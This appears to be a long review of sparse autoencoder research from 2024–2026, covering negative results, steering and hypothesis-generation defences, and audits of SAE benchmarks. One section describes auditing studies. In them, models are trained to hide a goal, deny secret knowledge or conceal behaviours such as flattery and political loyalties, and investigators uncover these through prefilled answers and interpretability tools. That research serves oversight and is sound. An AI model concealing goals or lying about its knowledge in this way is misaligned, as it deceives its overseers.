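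That team hadn't tested SAEs, which Hoagy Cunningham was working on in the same programme at the time. Their finding was a good result for a baseline, not a suppressed negative result about SAEs. That kind of result is also easy to overlook, because the method isn't new and nobody's reputation depends on it. If it had been better known, researchers publishing on SAEs in 2024 would have had less excuse for leaving out difference-in-means.

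Kantamneni and Engels had already posted encouraging early results, and it took them time to accept the idea of publishing a negative result. They wrote that "eventually, we realized that a rigorous negative is still an important contribution" (Subhash and Josh).

### Publishing on a forum

Smith and colleagues introduced their post as a list of snippets "which we didn't consider a good fit for turning into a paper". Without an informal outlet, Google DeepMind might never have published the best-known negative result about SAEs. The team had used this format since April 2024, and Anthropic has a similar one in its *Circuits Updates*. In the June 2026 issue, Anthropic still describes some items as minor points it is unlikely ever to write a paper about. The issue also includes new SAE work from Anthropic's fellowship programme.

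Informal publication is fast, but the work gets less checking beforehand. The Google DeepMind post went out with at least two "TODO" notes in place of links or references. Readers did some of the checking afterwards. One spotted a wrong label in a caption. Another objected that the new penalty on common latents had no principled basis, then apologised after finding much the same doubt in the post's conclusion. A conference reviewer might have asked for more, for example a second dataset or tests of whether the differences between SAEs were more than noise. But the comments also included the argument between Marks and Nanda over what the experiment meant, which at a conference would normally have stayed in private reviews.

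The post appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers share work, and a moderator chose to promote it as "curated". The moderator praised it for reporting negative results and for explaining how the team's views had changed without exaggerating the change, and added that the negative results and the change of view would have been enough even without the careful calibration. This is almost the reverse of the incentive Karl and colleagues describe, because the moderators rewarded the team for reporting that its method had underperformed.

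Ordinary readers seem to have liked it too. The post has a score of 117 on the forum's page for the series, Google DeepMind's *GDM Interp Progress Updates*. The team's first update was published as two posts, a summary with a score of 73 and a full version with 80. These scores depend on how many people were using the forum at the time, so they are only a weak sign of what readers value.

### What ICML accepted

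Critical work was also published formally. ICML, a large conference, accepted *SAEBench*, *AxBench* and the probing study for 2025, and each criticised either SAEs or the usual way of judging them.

However, two of the three papers also offered new tools or methods. *SAEBench* included a set of tests and more than 200 SAEs, and *AxBench* introduced a benchmark and a new method that did well on it. A reviewer who cared only about new tools and better scores could have accepted either one. The probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues is the best example of a negative result succeeding mainly on its own merits, because its main contribution was the finding that SAEs didn't help. Nobody outside the review process knows how many similar papers ICML rejected or how many researchers never submitted one, so three acceptances can't show that the bias had gone.

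Publishing a negative result, formally or informally, also lets other people challenge it. The Stanford team released AxBench's data and code, which allowed two researchers at the Technical University of Denmark to publish a partial rebuttal later (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026, in *Steering LLMs?*).

### Why the Google DeepMind post was so influential

The post had more influence than its experiment alone seems to justify. Smith and colleagues had written that the probing results weren't enough for them to change direction. Yet the introduction to *Sanity Checks* cites the post and AxBench as the recent negative results, and mentions the much larger 113-dataset study only later, in a list of other problems. Dan Hendrycks cited the team's decision as well as its data. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* is more careful, opening with the 113-dataset study and AxBench and later describing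 the post as echoing both.

One explanation is that the evidence persuaded people. The post drew on several studies besides its own. Few readers disputed the numbers, and most of the argument was about what they implied. The team's reputation can't explain why this post scored higher than its earlier ones, though the dramatic announcement might.

The other explanation is the team's standing. Wiblin's introduction to the July 2025 interview calls Nanda one of the founding figures of mechanistic interpretability. Marks, while criticising the choice of tasks, told Nanda that researchers were focusing more on downstream applications "thanks in part to you advocating for it", so Nanda's influence on the standard began before the post. Most of the supporting evidence was already public, and the main thing the post added was that a leading team had changed its plans. The probing study came out a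 month earlier, had far more data and shared two authors with the post, so it should have become the main reference if evidence were all that mattered.

People judge research partly by who is working on it. In an undated forum thread about other bad news for SAEs, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, someone from outside the field guessed that the criticism was overblown, because about half of mechanistic interpretability was SAE work and "it seems unlikely to me that so many talented people went astray". For anyone who reasons this way, a talented team cutting back its SAE research is a strong argument against SAEs, regardless of the team's AUROC scores.

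Some of what looks like deference to a famous team may be sensible. Google DeepMind's researchers had trained hundreds of SAEs and had presumably seen many small failures that they never wrote up. They also had good reason to want SAEs to succeed, so their admission deserves more weight than the same statement from a rival.

On the evidence so far, the team's standing and its decision seem to better explain why this post, rather than the probing study, became so prominent. The other studies help explain why so few people argued that the team was wrong about the results.

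Collecting the papers that cite the post, and recording whether each one relies on the experiment or on the decision, could help separate the two explanations, especially if the same were done for the probing study. Publication dates are less helpful, because AxBench, the probing study and the post all came out within about two months, and a research project takes longer than that to change direction.

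Another test is possible because the post supported some of its claims much better than others. The team had tested SAE probes but had only expressed doubts about transcoders and crosscoders. Researchers who were following the evidence should have become less interested in SAE probes and judged the related methods separately. A simultaneous drop in interest in all of them would suggest that researchers were deferring to the team.

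The most direct test would be to give researchers the same summary of the results, with the authors' names on half of the copies, and ask how much it changed their minds. ICML's review is a rough version of this test because it hides authors' names from reviewers. ICML accepted all three papers, although reviewers could have found the names by searching for the preprints.

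## Defences of sparse autoencoders under the new standard, 2025 to 2026

After AxBench and the 113-dataset study, researchers defended SAEs either by arguing that the tests used the wrong task or by accepting a test and trying to score better on it.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues, at Cornell and Berkeley, argued in June 2025 that the tests used the wrong kind of task. ICML published a revised version of their position paper in 2026 as *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. The paper classifies tasks by whether a concept is the input or the output. In the tests where SAEs had done worse than other methods, the researcher began with a concept: find the names of basketball players, make the model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge, remove what it knows about biosecurity. In other tasks the researcher begins with a question, such as what makes people click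 on a headline, and the answer is a concept. The paper calls such a concept unknown, meaning only that the researcher couldn't have picked it out beforehand. The concept itself can be familiar, as when a researcher discovers that surprise attracts clicks.

They think SAEs do worse than probes and prompting on known concepts for simple reasons. Like Kantamneni and colleagues, they point out that an SAE loses information that a probe can use. They add that prompting steers well because developers train models to follow instructions. But an SAE can produce a list of concepts nobody has thought of that is short enough to search, which neither a probe nor a prompt can easily do.

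They also argue that an SAE's errors matter less in discovery. Once a latent has suggested a concept, a researcher can label the texts for that concept directly and stop using the latent. A latent that misses some of the texts it should fire on detects the concept poorly, but it may still suggest the right idea. Labelling the texts protects researchers against false leads, but it won't reveal an important concept for which the SAE has no latent.

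The paper's main evidence is two positive results. One is a study by the same five authors on generating hypotheses from text. The other is Anthropic's 2025 work on how a language model reaches its answers, in which a unit for "rabbit" became active before the model began writing the line of verse that ended in that word. Anthropic found this with a method related to the SAE and confirmed it by intervening on the model. The intervention is good evidence that the finding was true, but it leaves open whether a simpler method would have found it.

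Some results don't fit the division between known and unknown concepts. Tilde Research found that SAEs beat the baselines it tried on a task involving regular expressions, which are a known concept. In the 113-dataset study, nobody had been looking for the punctuation flaw in the ChatGPT dataset, so it counts as an unknown concept, but an ordinary probe could also reveal it. The 2026 version of the position paper partly acknowledges this, noting "increasingly positive results" on known concepts.

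### Generating hypotheses from text

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, had already compared an SAE with other discovery methods in February 2025, four months before they proposed the distinction. Their method, HypotheSAEs, takes a collection of texts with an outcome attached to each and suggests what about the texts predicts the outcome. It has three steps:

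1. Train a small SAE, with roughly a thousand latents, on embeddings of the texts. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a whole text, so this SAE describes a dataset and not the workings of a chatbot.
2. Predict the outcome from the latents, using a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Adjust the penalty until exactly 20 latents remain.
3. Have GPT-4o read texts that activate each remaining latent strongly or weakly and describe the difference. Do this three times and keep the description that best predicts when the latent fires.

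Each description is a hypothesis. To test it, a smaller model labels fresh texts for all 20 concepts, and a regression measures whether each concept predicts the outcome after controlling for the other 19. Because running 20 tests makes a false positive more likely, the team required a p-value below 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025.

Movva and colleagues also proved a bound on how much predictive power a description can lose. Let S be the difference in the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts with a concept and texts without it. Then

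S(description) ≥ S(latent) − δ

For concepts that are rare in the texts, δ is about 1 minus the description's precision or recall, whichever is lower. In an invented example, a latent separates the outcomes by 0.30. If its description has a precision and recall of 0.9, the description must separate them by at least about 0.20. If precision and recall are only 0.7, the guaranteed separation falls to about zero, so the test on fresh texts is still necessary.

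The team compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. BERTopic groups the embeddings into topics. NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome and has a language model name its neurons. HypoGeniC gives labelled examples to a language model and asks it for hypotheses. The datasets were pairs of headlines that a website had shown to readers at random, restaurant reviews with star ratings, and speeches in the US Congress labelled by party. The table gives the number of significant hypotheses out of 20 for each dataset and the cost of analysing the speeches.

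| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total of 60 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | $11.02 |

Headlines that mentioned being surprised or shocked got more clicks, for example, and headlines that asked the reader a question got fewer. All 15 significant hypotheses about headlines still held when the team controlled for five hypotheses that an earlier study had found with a language model.

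The comparison was somewhat uneven. HypoGeniC used the smaller GPT-4o-mini to propose its hypotheses. HypoGeniC and NLParam were also given only 20,000 of the 114,000 training speeches, because they need a language model to read every example. But all the methods could use the full training set for headlines, where the SAE's lead was largest. The most direct test of whether the SAE is needed was to skip it and select entries of the embedding itself, which the position paper reports produced worse hypotheses.

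Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda, who co-wrote Google DeepMind's negative post, then worked on discovery themselves. With two MATS fellows, they used an SAE to label texts with thousands of concepts at once (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*). In one test, the team hid 10 texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the combinations, while a language model given the same texts found them only sometimes, depending on the order of the texts.

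Jiang and colleagues also compared different chatbots' answers to the same questions. Their SAE method found larger differences than two baselines built on language models, which cost two to eight times as much. They had put the baselines together themselves and mainly used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a low-cost model, so the baselines might do better with a stronger model or a better procedure.

Their most concrete discovery was in the training data of Tulu 3, an open chatbot. Answers to mathematics prompts with certain formatting tended to contain "I hope it is correct". The language-model baseline hadn't found this pattern. The team then wrote new prompts and confirmed that Tulu had learned the pattern and sometimes used the phrase when answering coding questions. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) reports that economists and other social scientists have also begun to use SAEs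 to suggest hypotheses.

### Finding what a model hides

Safety researchers want to do something harder, which is to discover a goal that a model conceals. In March 2025 Marks and others at Anthropic published an exercise that tested this. They had trained a model to do whatever it believed the scoring system used in its training would reward, and to hide this. Four teams that didn't know the goal investigated the model. Three found it, using SAEs, searches of the training data and attempts to trick the model into revealing it. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and failed.

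This exercise can't isolate the SAE's contribution, because the successful teams had both the model's internals and its training data, and the fourth team had neither. To measure it, researchers would need to run many similar investigations with and without the SAE, which is expensive with teams of people. Marks counted this exercise against interpretability in his argument with Nanda.

Two later studies, both with Marks as a co-author, ran this comparison with language models as the investigators. In the first, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a secret but deny knowing it. One model gave hints about a forbidden word, another followed coded instructions, and a third had learned the user's gender. To choose which latents to show the investigator, the team scored each latent by

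average activation on the chosen tokens × log(1 / how often the latent fires in general)

so that latents that fire on almost everything ranked low. This information made correct guesses more common than simple baselines did. But the researchers did better still by starting the model's answer for it, with words such as "My secret is:", and letting it continue. That needs no access to the activations.

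The larger test was *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues. It has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which combine 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, with four ways of training a model to have the behaviour and not confess it. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, using ordinary chat plus one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The team repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

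With chat alone, the investigator found the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using another language model to write many varied openings for the target to complete. The SAE tool gave little benefit on any type of model.

This counts against Peng and Movva's claim, because the investigator was looking for an unknown concept and their paper names auditing as a promising use. But the result is limited, because the SAE tool showed the investigator latents from only 50 generic prompts, which may not have brought out every behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that an investigator could get useful evidence from a tool and still fail to draw the right conclusion. Finally, the company Goodfire had trained the SAEs on the ordinary Llama, so they may have lacked latents for whatever the extra training added.

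Jiang and colleagues had used Goodfire's SAEs for the same layer of the same model and got good results, but their task and the competing methods were different. Comparing thousands of texts takes a language model a lot of compute, while a hidden behaviour may show up after a few well-chosen questions. An unknown concept gives an SAE an advantage only if simpler methods can't uncover it.

### Choosing latents that can steer

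Other researchers accepted AxBench's steering test and tried to improve the SAEs' score. AxBench had picked latents by their descriptions, which come from the text that makes a latent fire. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, pointed out that a latent can respond to a concept without making the model write about it. For example, when they turned up a latent that fires on the word "primary", the model eventually repeated "school school school", as if it had just read "primary". Turning up a different latent, which promotes the word "hair", produced a sensible sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

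To find latents of the second sort, they multiply a latent's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into words. This gives the 20 tokens that the latent most promotes. Then they feed the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", turn the latent up strongly, and see whether the highest-ranked of those tokens becomes a likely next word:

P = (1 − rank of the token / size of the vocabulary) × probability of the token

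output score = P with the latent turned up − P without

The calculation requires about one run of the model per latent and no labelled examples. Arad and colleagues then ran AxBench's steering test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
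| SAE, with the filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA finetuning, from AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, from AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper describes this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is true only relative to AxBench's published scores. The filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31 compared with the team's own rerun. The rest of the gain appeared before any filtering. Arad and colleagues suggested they may have drawn different instructions from AxBench's, or that the language model acting as judge was inconsistent. Either could also have changed the scores of LoRA and prompting, which they didn't rerun.

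The filtered average also covers only the concepts whose latents passed, while LoRA's average covers all of them. Even a much weaker threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the latents in a sample from all layers. The higher score doesn't help someone who wants to steer towards a concept whose latent failed the filter. But the result shows that AxBench's low average combined some latents that steer fairly well with many that hardly steer at all, and that a quick test can tell them apart in advance.

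### Labelling latents with supervision

Jørgensen and Hansen blamed Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions. In their partial rebuttal of May 2026, they replaced these with tags that people had put on posts in eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to physics. A post about baseball might be tagged "baseball" and "mlb".

For each post, their pipeline measures the share of tokens on which a latent fires. If the share is above a threshold, the latent "predicts" the tag. The pipeline tries thresholds from 5% to 95% and scores every pairing of a latent and a tag:

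match = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + w × false alarms + misses)

The weight w corrects for how common a tag is, so scores for rare and common tags are comparable. With the setting the researchers chose, a false alarm for a tag on 1% of posts counts about ten times as much as a miss. They dropped tags that had too few posts and dropped latents that had a very low output score by Arad's measure, then kept the 50 best tag-latent pairs. For each pair, they tried 20 steering strengths, chose the best on some instructions, and scored it on others.

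Their charts show that, with tags from several of the forums, SAE steering on Gemma 2 9B scored around 0.6, about as high as LoRA in AxBench. Prompting still scored clearly higher. The method also worked on a layer and four forums they had not used for tuning, but it did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

A control test with 100 randomly chosen latents and their Neuronpedia descriptions produced scores close to AxBench's, so a more lenient judge doesn't explain the gain. Latents the pipeline selected steered better than random ones even with their old descriptions, so both the selection and the new labels helped. Selection helped nearly as much without Arad's output score.

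The claim to match LoRA is weaker, because the two methods were tested on different concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the Stack Exchange tags than with Neuronpedia's descriptions, probably because a tag like "baseball" is easier to understand. LoRA might have scored higher with the tags too, but Jørgensen and Hansen compared their results with its old scores.

They also started from the latents that best matched a tag, whereas AxBench started from a concept and had to find a latent for it. AxBench had tried choosing latents with labelled examples, but this hadn't improved steering. Keeping only the 50 best matches makes the task easier, because the researchers never have to steer towards a concept that the SAE represents badly.

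Supervision removes part of the appeal of SAEs, because the pipeline can only name concepts that somebody has already tagged. The SAE itself still learns without labels, and one set of tagged posts can name many latents, while LoRA needs a training run for every concept. But anyone with enough posts about baseball could also steer with difference-in-means. Jørgensen and Hansen didn't test difference-in-means on their data, so they haven't shown that the SAE adds anything once the labels exist. Arad's filter avoids this problem because it uses no labels.

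Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend their method for products. They call steering with latents "controlled damage" to the model. With an "alcohol" latent turned up, Gemma correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. They consider the method useful for research, where steering can confirm that a latent does what its label says.

Later work has kept looking for better ways to choose latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the latents most strongly associated with a behaviour are often not the best for steering. It suggested adding others whose directions resemble a probe's, which again requires labels. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how hard a latent would be to steer with from the SAE's weights alone, based on how closely other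 latents' directions crowd around its own. The predictions were better than chance, with AUROCs from 0.61 to 0.82, but on Qwen3-8B they could only separate latents that steer from those that don't.

### Why discovery is harder to score

None of these defences went back to judging SAEs by sparsity and reconstruction. The steering papers kept AxBench's scale and baselines. Peng and Movva's team rejected probing and steering as the main tests, but their study of hypotheses still used named competitors and shared data, and it included a table of costs. They were extending the new standard to a different task. The audits applied the same standard to that task, and SAEs did worse.

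Researchers score a probe by comparing its answers with labels. Real discovery has no such labels, because nobody knows the answer yet. Researchers can plant an answer, as AuditBench did with hidden behaviours and Jiang and colleagues did with Croatian emojis. Similarly, Movva and colleagues checked whether HypotheSAEs recovered topics that people had already assigned to Wikipedia articles and bills. Planted answers are easy to score, but they are limited to what researchers can think of, and the way researchers plant them affects which tools can find them. In AuditBench, models trained on documents describing a behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on examples of it.

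When there is no planted answer, researchers can count the hypotheses that hold up on new data, but a true hypothesis may be useless. On restaurant reviews, HypoGeniC explained slightly more of the variance in ratings than HypotheSAEs (78% against 76%). One of HypoGeniC's most predictive hypotheses was that the reviewer "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which only restates a low rating. The SAE's hypotheses about food poisoning and rude staff are more informative to a restaurant owner, but the score doesn't measure this.

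People can judge usefulness directly. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) compares two methods of selecting hypotheses. It sets aside hypotheses from the two methods that mean the same thing and has experts rate the ones that only one method found. On classroom data, this left only a handful to rate. Expert ratings are also slow and depend on what the experts already know, so a benchmark can't easily repeat them for 200 SAEs. Experts can also only rate hypotheses that some method proposed, so a concept that every method missed doesn't lower any method's score.

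## Tests of the benchmarks themselves, 2026

By early 2026, both critics and defenders of SAEs were relying on a small set of shared scores, and two papers tested whether those scores were reliable. In February, Anton Korznikov and five colleagues published *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that had some parts fixed at random values. In May, David Chanin published *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit of SAEBench, which he had helped write. ICML's 2026 programme lists both papers.

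Random controls go back to Adebayo's work on saliency maps. Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied them to SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025). They trained SAEs on language models with random weights and got autointerp and reconstruction scores similar to those for trained models. Even when the weights are random, the input text has structure that an SAE can pick up. According to a commenter in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Karvonen, Marks and others replied that the results were valid but that the autointerp method partly explained them. The paper appeared at ICLR in 2026 under a new title that attributed the results to the metrics, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

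Korznikov's team kept the trained language model and randomised the SAE instead.

### Recovering invented features

The team began with artificial data, where it knew the true features. It drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and added about 20 of them at varying strengths to make each activation. It trained four SAE designs with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so each SAE had the right size and sparsity. To see whether an SAE had found a feature, the team took the cosine similarity between the feature and the nearest latent's direction, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It looked for values above 0.8.

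In the first version of the data, all features were equally common. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200.

In the second version, some features appeared in 1 of every 16 activations and others in 1 of every 300,000, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

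Missing more than 90% of the features is less drastic than it sounds, because the team's formula makes a few features active much more often than the rest. The most common 8% account for about 55% of all the times a feature is active. But someone searching a model for a rare and dangerous behaviour would be looking for one of the features the SAEs missed.

It is unclear how far this result applies to real SAEs. TopK and BatchTopK are closely related, so a gap between 99.9% and almost zero is surprising. The true number of active features also varied from one activation to the next, which BatchTopK is designed to handle. The team explains the gap by saying that TopK's stricter limit leaves training less room to find a wrong solution. Poor training settings could also explain it.

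The artificial data were also unusually crowded. If k random features are active in n dimensions, their combined interference with any one feature is typically about √(k/n) of that feature's strength. This is √(20/100), or 0.45, in the artificial data, but only √(160/2,304), or 0.26, for an SAE with an L0 of 160 on Gemma 2 2B. The artificial data were therefore harder in this respect, although the team argued that realistic data would only be harder, because real features are correlated and its own were independent. The team also found that TopK had no such advantage on real activations and concluded that TopK's success was an artefact of the artificial setup, but the other designs' failure could also be an artefact.

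Explained variance is still a poor measure of whether an SAE has found the right features, because an SAE can explain two-thirds of the variance while recovering only 3 of 3,200 features.

### SAEs with random parts

On real activations, where the true features are unknown, the team compared ordinary SAEs with three handicapped versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** As in Makelov's control, each latent's direction stays at its random starting value, and only the encoder can learn.
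- **Frozen encoder.** Random weights determine what each latent responds to. Training can adjust only the firing threshold and the decoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Directions start out random and can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting point.

The team trained all of them on the same data with the same settings, using two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B. The handicapped SAEs scored about the same as the ordinary ones: 0.87 against 0.90 on an autointerp test of interpretability, where guessing would score 0.5; 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing with a single latent; and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, measured by the RAVEL score. If the usual metrics reward an SAE for learning real features, the ordinary SAEs should have scored much higher than the handicapped ones.

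Each of those figures comes from whichever handicapped version did best on that metric. The fuller results, for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on Gemma's middle layer, are more mixed:

| Version | Variance explained | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
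| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single handicapped version matched the ordinary SAE on every measure. The team trained each kind three times and tested the differences for significance across all the models and layers. Ordinary SAEs were significantly better on variance explained in all 30 comparisons, on one-latent probing in 21 of 30, and on causal editing in 20 of 30. With only three runs each, a difference that isn't significant may still be real, so the abstract's statement that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong.

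The editing results on the other two layers are inconclusive. All the scores there, including the ordinary SAEs', were between 0.48 and 0.54, and an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5 because RAVEL averages its Cause and Iso scores.

The handicapped SAEs are also less random than their names suggest. A frozen-decoder SAE still has a fully trainable encoder, and probing uses only the encoder. Chanin showed this in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by shuffling the decoder directions of a *Gemma Scope* SAE, giving each latent another latent's direction. The SAE's probing and autointerp scores did not change beyond noise, but its RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

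The soft-frozen decoder requires each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This lets it turn by up to 37 degrees, so it can end up as 0.8 parts random direction and 0.6 parts something learned. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any given feature, while a soft-frozen one can reach about 0.6. Korznikov's team calculated that a feature has practically no chance of lying within a latent's reach, but that calculation only covers latents that point straight at the feature, and one that points partly towards it may still be useful. A stricter test supports the team's argument better. When the team raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which leaves room for only 0.31 parts of learned direction, the losses were small for such a tight restriction, with one-latent probing falling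 from 0.659 to 0.637 and causal editing from 0.728 to 0.681.

Chanin also tested an SAE with entirely random weights, adjusted to have the same L0 as the trained one. It did worse on all six scores in his audit, including five-latent probing (0.744, against 0.858 for the trained SAE) and RAVEL (0.291, against 0.697). The metrics can therefore be used to tell an untrained SAE from a trained one, but a reader who saw only the 0.744 could easily mistake it for the score of a weak but working SAE.

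A high score on probing or autointerp isn't evidence that an SAE has found a model's own concepts unless it is well above what a partly random SAE gets. With 73,728 latents, some will line up with "is a nurse" or "is in French" by luck. The results are much weaker evidence against SAEs than against the metrics, because an SAE full of real features could get the same scores as one without them if the metric doesn't distinguish them. Korznikov's team described its findings as "a critique of current evaluation methodology, not a verdict against SAEs".

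It recommended that anyone proposing a new SAE design train the three handicapped versions alongside it, score them all on the same metrics, repeat the training where possible, and look at the gap on each metric separately. Training all three once takes about 36 hours on one graphics card.

### How much a score varies by chance

Chanin audited six scores from SAEBench: its original sparse probing test, the newer sae-probes version, TPP, SCR, autointerp and RAVEL. He left out absorption, which tests for one specific fault, and unlearning, which needs a chat model.

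In his first test, he scored the same SAE five times, changing only the random seed, so any difference between the scores was noise. From their standard deviation s, he calculated how far apart two SAEs' scores must be before a researcher who has scored each SAE once should believe the difference.

The gap between two independent scores has a standard deviation of s√2. If s were known exactly, a gap would be significant at the usual 95% level when it exceeded 1.96 × √2 × s, or 2.77s. But s is itself an estimate from five runs, so the multiplier has to come from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which gives 2.78 instead of 1.96:

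smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

For one-latent sparse probing, s is 0.009, so two scores must differ by 3.93 × 0.009, or about 0.035. These are some of the results for a *Gemma Scope* SAE with 65,000 latents:

| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
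| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference between scores is nearly as large as the score itself. sae-probes is about nine times less noisy than the original probing test, although both test whether a latent matches a labelled concept. It averages over 113 datasets instead of 5 and chooses each probe's regularisation strength by cross-validation, so a single unusually good or bad probe affects the result less.

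By this standard, the gap between the probing scores in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 0.721 and 0.692, would be too small to trust if each score came from a single run, but each is an average of three. The threshold covers only the noise from scoring an SAE. Training the same design again produces a different SAE, which adds more noise.

### Telling SAEs apart

A researcher with a new SAE design needs a score that can distinguish it from the old one. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. For each metric, he divided the spread between the four SAEs by the random jitter within each SAE's training run. A ratio of 1 means the differences between SAEs are no bigger than the jitter.

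Reconstruction error had a ratio of about 14. The best of the newer scores was sae-probes, at 5.4 to 6.6, followed by one-latent sparse probing at 4.2. RAVEL had 2.6 and autointerp 1.8. SCR and TPP ranged from just over 1 to 3.9, depending on how many latents the test switches off.

The clearest signal came from reconstruction error, the metric that the newer ones were supposed to replace. Reconstruction error had always been precise, but its consistency doesn't answer the complaint that it measures the wrong thing.

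Next, Chanin compared four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in a single training setting, with three training runs of each. Only 7 of 34 scores differed among the four versions by more than chance would explain: four measures of reconstruction, sae-probes with one and with five latents, and RAVEL. On several of the others, including one-latent sparse probing and SCR at its usual settings, a different version scored best in each of the three rounds of training. The metrics gave broadly similar rankings of the first four SAEs, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, but their rankings of the Matryoshka versions were almost unrelated, at 0.08. Many SAE papers propose changes of about this size, and a table of SAEBench scores from one run of each SAE often can't show whether such a change helped.

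When the tests switched off 500 latents, SCR and TPP scores both fell as training went on. SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even when the test switched off only 10. These falling scores didn't prove that the metrics were broken, since the SAEs might really have become worse at something during training. To find out whether the metrics were at fault, Chanin needed SAEs whose quality he already knew.

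### Checking scores against known features

He used SynthSAEBench, which he had built with Adrià Garriga-Alonso to generate artificial activations. It has 16,384 known features, about five times as many as Korznikov's team used, and they are related in ways that real concepts might be. Two-thirds of them form trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, and two features with the same parent are never active together. For example, "poodle" and "beagle" could be two such features under "dog".

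Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on these activations, with 4,096 latents each. He measured their true quality by pairing each latent with a feature and averaging the cosine similarities. Then he built artificial versions of three SAEBench tests and checked whether better SAEs got better scores. Autointerp and RAVEL need real language, so he couldn't check them this way.

Sparse probing passed. With one latent, its rank correlation with true quality was 0.70 for single features that the SAEs had room to learn and, as it should be, 0.01 for features too rare for SAEs of this size to learn.

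TPP failed at its standard setting of 10 latents, with a correlation of −0.03. Oddly, it did better (0.42) on the features that the SAEs had no room for. With 500 latents the correlation rose to 0.60, but at that setting TPP declines during training.

SCR looked acceptable with 10 latents, where its scores had a correlation of 0.65 with SAE quality. However, Chanin had also built a perfect SAE, which used the true features as its directions and always had the correct activations, and it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents the correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to get lower scores. On other versions of the artificial data, the correlation at 10 latents ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, but each figure comes from only five trained SAEs.

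Chanin advised researchers to stop using both TPP and SCR. No setting of TPP passes all the tests, because the score is too noisy with few latents and declines with training when it uses many. The case against SCR rests mainly on the perfect SAE and the change of sign, and is stronger for large numbers of latents than for 10.

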